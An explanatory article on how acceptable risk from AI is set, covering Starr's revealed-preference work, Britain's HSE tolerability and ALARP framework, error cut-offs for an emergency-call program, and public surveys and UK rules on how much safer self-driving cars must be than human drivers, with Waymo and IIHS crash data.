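# How Social Science and Technical Testing Are Combined to Decide What Risk from AI Is Acceptable

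## What acceptable risk means and how it can be set

An acceptable risk is one that the people entitled to decide judge worth taking, given its benefits, the alternatives and who would bear the harm. The idea developed in the regulation of nuclear power stations, chemical works, aircraft and medicines, and regulators, companies and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Testing an AI system gives an estimate of how often it fails, but does not determine how much failure people should have to tolerate. To address that question, researchers have turned to surveys, public deliberation, consultation with those affected, field trials and structured forecasts by experts. Most of the difficulty lies in combining this evidence with the test results.

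Suppose a program analyses emergency calls and flags probable cardiac arrests. In trials it misses 5 of every 100 arrests and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 other calls. An ambulance service with 100,000 calls a year, 1,000 of them arrests, could expect 950 correct flags, 50 missed arrests and 1,980 false alarms, so about two flags in three would be wrong. Whether the program should take over this job from dispatchers depends on local conditions as well as these error rates. It probably should if the dispatchers now miss 250 arrests a year, but probably not if they miss 40. The harm from false alarms also varies. Sending an ambulance needlessly does little harm in a town where crews are waiting at the station, but someone may die as a result in a city where every crew is already out.

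### Three separate questions

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews how well existing risk management practices fit the most capable AI models. It prioritizes the Guide 51 definition over the broader one in the general standard ISO 31000, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on objectives. The narrower definition keeps attention on people who might get hurt, while the broader one also covers risks such as a developer missing a launch date.

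How large a risk is, whether it is worth taking, and who may decide are separate questions that need different evidence. The size of a risk is mostly a matter of measurement, though somebody has to choose which harms to count. Whether it is worth taking depends on value judgments about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, and what benefit would make up for either. Who may decide is a matter of law and politics. An ambulance service might know its program's error rates precisely and be convinced that the benefits justify them, but still have no right to accept those errors on behalf of patients in the next county, whose crews it borrows.

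AI researchers have put most of their effort into measurement, mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score and compare systems. Benchmark results feed into minimum performance requirements, but *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observed that benchmarks "rarely define what constitutes 'adequate' performance for a given policy context". In the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptability at the planning stage, before it analyses any risk. In AI evaluation, people often get the score first and then argue over whether it is good enough.

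### Older ways of setting a limit

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known early attempt at a general answer in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He reasoned that trial, error and correction had already led society to acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it causes. If so, an analyst can work out those balances from accident statistics. Researchers use the term revealed preference for this method of inferring what people accept from the risks they already take or put up with.

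Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, then plotted risk against benefit for a few activities, some voluntary and others hard to avoid, such as living with electric power. People appeared to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. They also seemed to judge other dangers against the ordinary death rate from disease.

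Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. Miners earn a basic wage whatever the danger, so they subtracted $2 an hour for it, and the relation between risk and pay became nearly linear instead of cubic. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, including natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Without that point, the exponent was about six. The two fitted curves crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 separated them. Individual points also depended heavily on how benefits were estimated. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 with another defensible method.

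Otway and Cohen concluded that the results depended too heavily on assumptions and on how the data were handled. They also acknowledged that Starr had given caveats that later users of his numbers dropped. The qualitative claim that people accept more danger when they can control or avoid it still stands, and Otway and Cohen accepted it too.

Another way to set acceptable risk is to ask people, in a survey or experiment, what they would accept. Their answers are called expressed preferences. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues reported a survey of 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. For each of 30 activities and technologies, the members judged the present risk, the benefit, and the level of risk that would be acceptable. The researchers also studied nine attributes of the risks, such as whether people take them voluntarily and how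 well scientists understand them.

The participants saw little systematic relation between current risks and benefits, and generally thought current risks were too high. Risk rose with benefit only when the researchers replaced current risk levels with the levels participants called acceptable. The nine attributes reduced to two dimensions, which predicted how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. These findings count against Starr's premise. If people think present risks are too high, accident statistics record what they endure, and nobody can infer from them what people would choose.

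Expressed preferences have their own weakness, because respondents do not have to make any trade-offs when they answer. Someone can ask for a far safer car without paying for it or giving up the journey. The 1978 sample was also small and unusual, so it is unclear whose preferences it measured. A bigger sample would resolve that doubt, but respondents would still not face the trade-offs.

In cost-benefit analysis, officials put a money value on the harm that a measure would prevent and compare it with the cost of the measure. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, appraisal guidance for officials, presents such analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to spend on reducing deaths and other harms, given its other needs. The value of a life in these calculations usually comes from labour markets. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports that American workers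 who face an extra annual risk of death of one in 100,000 earn on average $61 a year more, which gives a value of $6.1 million (100,000 times $61). This figure means that removing a one-in-100,000 risk of death from one person is worth about $60, and is not strictly the price of a life.

Cost-benefit calculations do not limit the risk to any individual. A large enough total benefit can justify almost any danger to a few people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of how it reaches decisions, makes this a central objection to relying on costs and benefits alone. The wage figures are also less reliable than they look. In the American coal mines that Otway and Cohen examined, larger mines generally paid better and had fewer accidents, so higher pay was not simply compensation for greater danger.

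The remaining approach is to require that a new system do no worse than the one it would replace. The best-known number of this kind comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that any failure condition that would be catastrophic for a large passenger aircraft be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators allowed all the systems together one catastrophe in ten million flight-hours. They then divided this allowance among the potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which they assumed numbered about 100 per aircraft.

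Acceptable risk can be set as a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. If the limit for an aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, no test before it enters service could confirm that the design meets it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead use the failure rates of components, and backup systems that fail independently, to argue that the design is safe enough. That kind of argument is much harder to make for software that has learned its behaviour from data.

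Comparison treats the existing risk as a fair baseline, but the people who live with that risk may never have consented to it. Nobody asked pedestrians whether they accepted the death rate that came with cars. Starr himself acknowledged that authorities or dogma could distort the public's acceptance of involuntary risks, and the League of Women Voters members plainly did not think they had agreed to the risk levels of 1978. People may also reasonably demand more safety from a machine than from a human, and surveys about self-driving cars bear directly on this point.

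### The British tolerability framework

HSE sorted the criteria that regulators use into three pure types and chose to combine them, because each causes problems when applied everywhere. An equity-based criterion gives every individual a right to some level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk, but fixed limits tend to push officials towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of a safety measure against the harm it prevents, but it sets no upper limit on risk. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, so a furniture workshop would have to be as clean as a medicines factory.

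HSE combined these parts into a framework with three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE rules them out whatever their benefits, save in exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom and are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks are in between. In HSE's usage, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with for its benefits only while those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Equity governs the top of the scale, utility governs most of the rest, and HSE expects good technical practice throughout.

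HSE attached numbers to the boundaries for risks of death.

| Who or what is at risk | Boundary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| An individual worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | Above this, unacceptable for any but fairly exceptional groups |
| A member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 per year | Above this, unacceptable |
| Any individual, worker or public | 1 in 1 million per year | Below this, broadly acceptable |
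| A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year | Above this, intolerable |

The figures came more from politics than from mathematics. HSE took the limits for workers and the public from its earlier work on nuclear power stations, and they reflected international agreements and the activities hardest to control. The level of one in a million is based on a comparison with a person's risk of dying from all causes, which averages about one in a hundred per year over a lifetime, ten thousand times higher. The criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement about one place into a general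 guideline, but warned that it might not hold for burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

In practice, the upper limits rarely determine regulators' decisions. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers in Britain and 1 in 14,564 for mining and quarrying, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. What HSE calls societal concerns often matter more. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable line, yet HSE pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks because the danger fell unfairly on their tenants. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for commercial adventure activities. The historic death rate was low, but public consultation had confirmed that people wanted licensing. A regulator who looked only at average death rates would miss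 both cases, because an average can hide how a risk is distributed.

Most day-to-day decisions depend on the ALARP condition, which comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and puts the burden on whoever creates the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, summarizes the condition as two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? Operators can reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance expresses this disproportion as a ratio of cost to benefit. Operators must accept a ratio of at least 1, and a higher one as the risk nears the intolerable limit. HSE mentioned a suggested upper value of 10 but acknowledged that it was still unclear how the ratio should rise.

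Suppose 100 workers at a plant each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death per year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 100 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.2 deaths on average. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death avoided, that benefit is worth £330,000. A plain cost-benefit test would require the operator to fit the valve if it cost up to that amount. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit rises to £3.3 million. The factor is a value judgement in favour of safety, and an inspector who chose 3 instead of 10 would lower the limit to £990,000 on the same evidence about the valve.

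The limit on large accidents was less strict in practice than its wording suggested. By about 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit of one in 5,000 per year. But HSE's policy, set out in the same guidance as these estimates, was not to enforce reductions where the only ground was this risk of multiple deaths. Instead, it expected operators to look voluntarily for low-cost improvements, and for bigger ones as plants neared the end of their lives. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still describes the tolerability of risk as central to its decision-making framework.

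These numbers are hard to apply to AI, partly because they concern death, and many AI systems do other kinds of harm, such as causing a wrongful investigation or a lost job. HSE handles non-fatal injuries by comparing how society rates them against death, which is possible for deafness but much harder for humiliation. A more basic obstacle is that the numbers require an estimate of the probability of harm. For many toxic substances nobody can make one, so HSE instead set maximum concentrations in workplace air, based on what the most difficult workplaces can reasonably achieve, with no stated probability of harm. Developers of the most capable AI models similarly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, because they cannot yet calculate the risk.

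### Where to put the cut-off

Many AI systems output a probability, and somebody must choose the cut-off above which it leads to action. Any cut-off produces two kinds of error. A false alarm means acting on someone who should have been left alone, and a missed case means failing to act when action was needed. For a given system, lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

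Expected values give a rule for choosing. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency call concerns a cardiac arrest. Call *B* the benefit of sending a crew when it does, and *H* the harm of sending one when it does not, both measured against sending nobody. The expected value of acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

and acting is worthwhile when this is above zero. Moving the second term across gives *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*. So the service should act when

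*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Suppose a missed arrest is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The harm of missing an arrest is the benefit forgone, so *B* = 19*H*, and the cut-off is *H*/(*H* + 19*H*) = 1/20, or 5%. Counting gives the same result. Among 100 calls that each have a 5% probability, 5 are arrests and 95 are not. Sending crews to all of them brings benefits of 5 × 19*H* = 95*H* and harms of 95*H*, so the benefits equal the harms. On these values, it is right to send a crew even when the odds are nearly 19 to 1 that nobody needs it. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule of this form in 1975 for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

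The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how harmful a cut-off assumes each error to be. A cut-off of 20% implies that a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 50% implies that the two are equally bad. Programmers often leave the cut-off at 50% because it is their software's default, even though perhaps no one involved thinks the two errors are equally bad.

The rule gives sound answers only if the probabilities are right, so that about 5 in 100 of the calls that score 5% really are arrests. *H* must also stay constant, which it will not if each false alarm ties up a crew and makes the next one more dangerous. A more serious problem, which cost-benefit analysis shares, is that the rule adds *H* and *B* together without regard to who receives them. It therefore treats a false alarm that hurts one person to protect another exactly like one that a patient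 would have risked for her own health. HSE's remedy, a ceiling on what any individual must bear, can be added to a cut-off as well as to a cost-benefit sum. Testing cannot supply the figure of 19, which has to come from somebody's judgement of the two harms.

### From test to decision

AI often has no regulator in HSE's position to make that judgement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deliberately prescribed no level of risk tolerance in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Each organisation decides how much risk it is ready to bear, within the limits of law and custom. This is practical, since one number could hardly suit both a music recommender and a ventilator. But it also means that the organisation that profits from a system may decide how much harm to others is acceptable, and can later change the limit it set. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus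 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) noted that some AI companies had recently revised their safety frameworks when earlier risk thresholds were crossed or when regulations took effect.

A fuller procedure starts with a technical test, followed by an impact study, a public or stakeholder judgement, a decision and then monitoring. The technical test estimates how often the system errs, on which cases and for whom. It can give only a minimum estimate of rare or severe harm because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the system can do.

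An impact study examines what happens to people and institutions once a system is in use, ideally with a comparison group. For the ambulance service, this would mean counting survivors and delayed crews in districts with and without the program. Schwartz and colleagues similarly note that a benchmark can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but learning whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires a program evaluation. Bengio and colleagues call the assessment of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research", and they attribute this to the nature of the effects, which lie partly in the future and spread through whole systems. They recommend field tests that expand in stages, as drug trials do, from small controlled settings to ordinary use as side effects are discovered. They also list practical thresholds for unacceptable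 risk as a problem that still needs research.

Once there is evidence about consequences, it makes sense to ask people what they would accept. A survey can do this cheaply. Deliberative research takes longer because members of the public receive evidence and discuss it before they give a judgement, which partly addresses the complaint that survey answers are uninformed. Stakeholder consultation asks the people and organisations with something at stake, who know more about the setting but also have interests in the outcome. The results can inform *H* and *B*, a ceiling on individual harm, or a decision not to have the system at all.

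After any of these exercises, someone with the authority to decide still has to do so. HSE wrote that success at this stage depends on decisions that reflect society's ethical and value preferences, and admitted that this is hard where the parties differ over fundamental values. It also wanted regulators to be open about their assumptions and why they chose one way of estimating a risk over another, so that people who dislike the outcome can at least see how it was reached.

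Monitoring is the last step, and its results can mean repeating the process from the start. HSE's procedure includes a review of whether the controls had the intended effect, whether the original estimates and assumptions were sound, and whether the public's concerns have changed. An ambulance service would want to check after a year whether callers, crews or the mix of emergencies had changed so much that a score of 5% no longer matched an actual rate of 5%.

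## Self-driving cars: how much safer than a human driver?

A self-driving car does all the driving on the roads and in the conditions its developer designed it for. These cars already carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers are the obvious baseline for judging them, and police keep records of human crashes. Someone still has to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with, and whether matching them is enough.

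### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed the expressed preferences of 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. They derived this figure from a regression; none of the respondents named it or compared the two kinds of car.

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a set of follow-up studies by Liu, Wang and Vincent, describes the method in detail. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations and randomly gave each of them a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 239 responses to the first questionnaire and 260 to the second. Respondents read some road casualty statistics, then marked each of a series of possible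 risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The risks of death had eight levels, from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in 10 million.

The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. This gave them, for each kind of car, the percentage of people who accepted each level of risk. They then fitted a line of the form

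*A* = *a* − *b* log₁₀ *f*

where *A* is the percentage who accept and *f* is the yearly risk of death. The slope *b* is the number of percentage points of acceptance lost each time the risk grows tenfold. At any given risk, fewer people accepted self-driving cars, so their line lay lower. To turn this gap into a safety factor, the researchers used the lines in reverse. They picked a level of acceptance and worked out what risk would produce it for each kind of car. Half of the respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but only 0.5 per million from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.2. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the ratio was 4.7.

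Because the questionnaires were assigned at random, the lower acceptance of self-driving cars is good evidence that these people held the machines to a stricter standard. The evidence for the exact ratio is much weaker. Each line fits its data closely, but it runs through only eight points, each an average of answers from more than 200 people. A close fit to averages does not show that any individual would switch from "no" to "yes" when a car became five times as safe.

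The ratio is also very sensitive to how people react to small numbers. If the two lines are parallel, the ratio equals 10 to the power *g*/*b*, where *g* is the gap between them in percentage points and *b* is the drop in acceptance for each tenfold rise in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that acceptance drops by 20 points for each tenfold rise and that self-driving cars get 14 points less at every level. The ratio is then 10^(14/20), or about 5. If respondents barely distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, so that acceptance drops by only 10 points, the same 14-point gap gives 10^(14/10), or about 25. People who are bad with small numbers will therefore seem to demand much safer machines. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that limited numeracy could distort the relationship, though they got similar ratios in China when they expressed risk per kilometre driven instead of per person.

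Another reason for caution is that respondents also found the existing risk on the roads unacceptable. China had about 188 road deaths per million people a year, roughly 90 times what half of the sample would accept from human drivers and 376 times what they would accept from self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues used the gap between existing and accepted risk as a second criterion. Using terms from the British tolerability framework, they called a four- to fivefold improvement "tolerable" and a hundredfold one "broadly acceptable". But respondents presumably kept taking buses and crossing streets, and they were not asked to weigh the risk of travel against its benefits.

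### Why people want more than parity

When the researchers repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, the average ratio for deaths was 5.5. For injuries it was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. The "four to five" figure therefore applies to deaths, and people seem to ask for a somewhat lower ratio for milder harms.

Liu and colleagues then looked for reasons by asking 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car. They told the students that the driver or car was as safe as human drivers are on average. On a ten-point scale, the students rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.4 with the human driver and 4.7 with the self-driving car. They also reported more fear and less trust of the car, but only trust explained the lower acceptance of risk in the statistical analysis. The pattern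 recurred among 273 Korean students, although fear helped to explain why they were less willing to ride. The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so these explanations rest on correlations. Students who distrusted the car may also have doubted that it was as safe as they were told, which would be a reasonable response to a new technology.

In a final test, Liu and colleagues told 120 young Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. Their acceptance of the risk was almost identical to that of the earlier Korean group who had imagined a human driver (4.61 against 4.62), although they were still more afraid. Liu and colleagues took this as confirmation of the four-to-five figure, but the evidence is weak because they tested no other multiple. A taxi twice as safe might also have closed the gap, since the original difference was only about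 half a point.

Part of the demand may come from how people see their own driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated themselves as better than average drivers. To such people, a car that is slightly safer than the average driver sounds less safe than driving themselves. The paper also cites 2024 work which found that people prefer less automation for themselves than for others because they rate their own ability highly, not because they think less of the cars.

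Most drivers can be safer than average. If 90 drivers cause one crash each and another 10 cause eleven each, the average is two, and 90% of the drivers are below it. People who drive drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone also raise the real average, so a sober, attentive person who switches to a self-driving car with an average crash rate could be worse off. But too many people believe they belong to the safer group, and they overestimate how much safer they are.

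Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan traced extreme safety demands to other causes in 2021. According to Rafe and Das, one of these is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm does as well or better. People are also more outraged when a machine causes harm than when a person does, and would rather have a human in control during a crash even if the outcome is the same.

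### Should a regulator follow these demands?

These motives are not equally good reasons for extra safety, though a regulator who adopted the fivefold figure would be treating them as if they were. Overconfidence is a factual error. It has little bearing on robotaxis, whose passengers would often otherwise be riding with another driver, and none on pedestrians. Distrust of a company's safety claims is more reasonable, but independent testing addresses it better than a stricter limit would, because a company that exaggerates can claim to meet any limit. The strongest reason for extra safety is that some people have the risk imposed on them. Pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to share the road with self-driving cars, and HSE's framework sets a lower ceiling on risk for members of the public than for workers. But pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to share the road with human drivers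 either, and Rafe and Das cite research in which they viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Ignorance can also lead people to demand less safety than they intend. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a survey by the British consultancy DG Cities, asked people to guess how many were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. These people would expect a car that is "as safe as a human driver" to be safer than it is.

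Strict safety requirements can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves, of the American research institute RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Liu and colleagues report that in RAND's 2017 projections, the early policy saved up to hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years and, in some cases, more than half a million more over 30 years. Waiting forgoes the small immediate gain in safety. It also slows later improvement, on the assumption that cars get safer by driving more on real roads.

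Liu and colleagues replied that cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still be involved in many deaths. Because people judge crashes by self-driving cars more harshly than equivalent human ones, allowing the cars early could put people off the technology and save fewer lives overall. The surveys by Liu and colleagues do not test this forecast about public behaviour. Whether early deployment saves more lives also depends on how much the cars learn from public roads rather than from simulation and supervised trials. Where public deployment adds little, a regulator loses less by waiting. Even then, RAND's argument makes it hard to defend a fivefold requirement as the cautious option, because people keep dying at the existing rate during every year of delay. Liu and colleagues thought a middle ground might be needed and did not intend their figures for immediate regulatory use.

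### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a human drives safely.

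The phrase won out over several alternatives. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which reviewed the law for the government, had consulted on three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers publish a standard. When the government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Act then made that standard the minimum but allowed a higher one.

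Between June and September 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to apply the standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's summary, records 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers 9, and developers or manufacturers 7. No disability group replied. Several respondents thought the standard was too low, because the machines can see in every direction and do not get distracted, and the public might not accept them without a clear improvement in safety. One suggestion was a tenfold improvement. Others said a higher standard would raise costs, delay deployment and postpone the safety benefits. RAND and Liu and colleagues disagree in much the same way, but some of the respondents had a financial interest in the outcome.

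The Department for Transport also commissioned deliberative research into public views. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people, in Leicester, in Stirling, and for residents of Acle and nearby villages in rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each area. Participants watched a video about self-driving cars, questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures, worked through road scenarios and ranked kinds of safety evidence. They also completed surveys before and after.

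After learning more about the subject in workshops, participants were more favourable to the government's standard for self-driving vehicles, the careful and competent driver. The share who thought it a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% to 72.6%. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, while outright opposition fell from 17.2% to 10.7%.

The facilitators showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average driver, as a "golden standard". The researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Without this explanation, participants disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. Some thought half of all drivers qualified, while others wanted the top 5%. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers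 in Leicester did. So the 72.6% supported a benchmark that the organisers had described as very demanding. The researchers recommended that the official criteria equate careful and competent driving with that of the very best drivers.

When workshop participants were asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes such as collision data. Participants did not want manufacturers to set the standard or certify their own cars. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, and seldom in terms of casualty rates. When the facilitators presented a road incident, participants rarely excused the driver and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Some would probably be disappointed if a self-driving car met the legal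 standard and still crashed.

### What entered the draft

The government published the workshop research on 17 June 2026, together with its draft principles. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposed ten. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
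4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the particular territory where they operate

The public most clearly influenced the form of the draft. Workshop participants and most respondents to the call for evidence had described driving as a set of behaviours, and the department built its principles on five themes that both groups raised: control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and changing conditions. The principle of improving safety for everyone came more from the call for evidence, where 85% of those who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. It is meant to prevent a fall in average casualties from hiding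 a disproportionate rise in risk for a group such as motorcyclists.

Other public views had less effect on the draft. It sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, which the department describes as better than average. It does not refer to the top 5% of drivers, the very best drivers or the advanced driving test, although participants had liked the idea of using that test as a benchmark. Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human data should use drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and obedient to traffic rules. A fairly ordinary driver fits that description on a good day, and it is a less demanding benchmark than the one the workshop participants endorsed. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter reading of "careful and competent", under which the driver would have to be good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

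The department gave several reasons for not setting a higher standard. Industry respondents had pointed out that nobody had defined or measured one, and that many of the behaviours associated with one were already part of careful and competent driving. A higher British standard would also add to the requirements of a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, slowing authorisation and delaying the expected safety benefits. The regulation uses the careful and competent driver as its general safety concept. It would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe, and report on the car's performance in use. As of June 2026, the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted.

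International alignment is a strong argument, since a car that has to pass different tests in every country will reach some countries late or never. Measurement is a weaker argument, because "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either, and the department's own workshop participants complained that it was vague.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Self-driving vehicles have not yet operated at scale in Britain, so nobody could collect enough data in the short to medium term. Some local collision records are unreliable, and casualty figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. The department therefore assumes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Behaviour tests alone cannot confirm this assumption, so the annual monitoring that the Act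 requires will have to test it.

The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### How many miles would be enough?

One can check the department's point about data with a short calculation. Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of driving *N* miles without a death is then *e*^(−*rN*), which is about 5% when *rN* is 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death, one can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below about 3/*N* per mile.

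A typical death rate on American roads is 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death, or 1.25 billion to show that it was five times safer. Rafe and Das give an estimate of 36,640 American road deaths for 2025. Dividing that by the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2022 gives about 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the two requirements to roughly 260 million and 1.3 billion miles.

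Even a very safe fleet might fail such a test. A fleet five times safer than the 1.2 baseline has only about a 55% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the mileage needed to show parity from 250 million to about 395 million. The calculation also assumes the fleet's driving never changes, but developers keep updating the software, so the earliest miles may be poor evidence of how safe the current cars are. And a national death rate includes deaths on motorways and country roads, where a city robotaxi may never drive.

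Analysts can get an answer sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. They then have to assume that cars causing fewer injuries will also cause fewer deaths. This assumption is plausible for ordinary collisions, but less certain for a rare software fault that could affect a whole fleet at once.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its cars had about 3, regardless of who was at fault. The company also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86%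 fewer that injured cyclists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This restriction was necessary because companies must report even trivial contact to the federal government, which human drivers never do. According to Carrier Management (2026), the IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies would have reached the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

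The table converts the reductions into "times as safe", the measure used in the Chinese and Korean surveys. The IIHS figure for injuries comes from Streetsblog USA (2026).

| Type of crash | Comparison by | Reduction | Times lower than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 95% | 19 |
| Any injury | Waymo | 82% | 5.6 |
| Any injury | IIHS | 81% | 5.3 |
| Police-reportable | IIHS | 68% | 3.1 |

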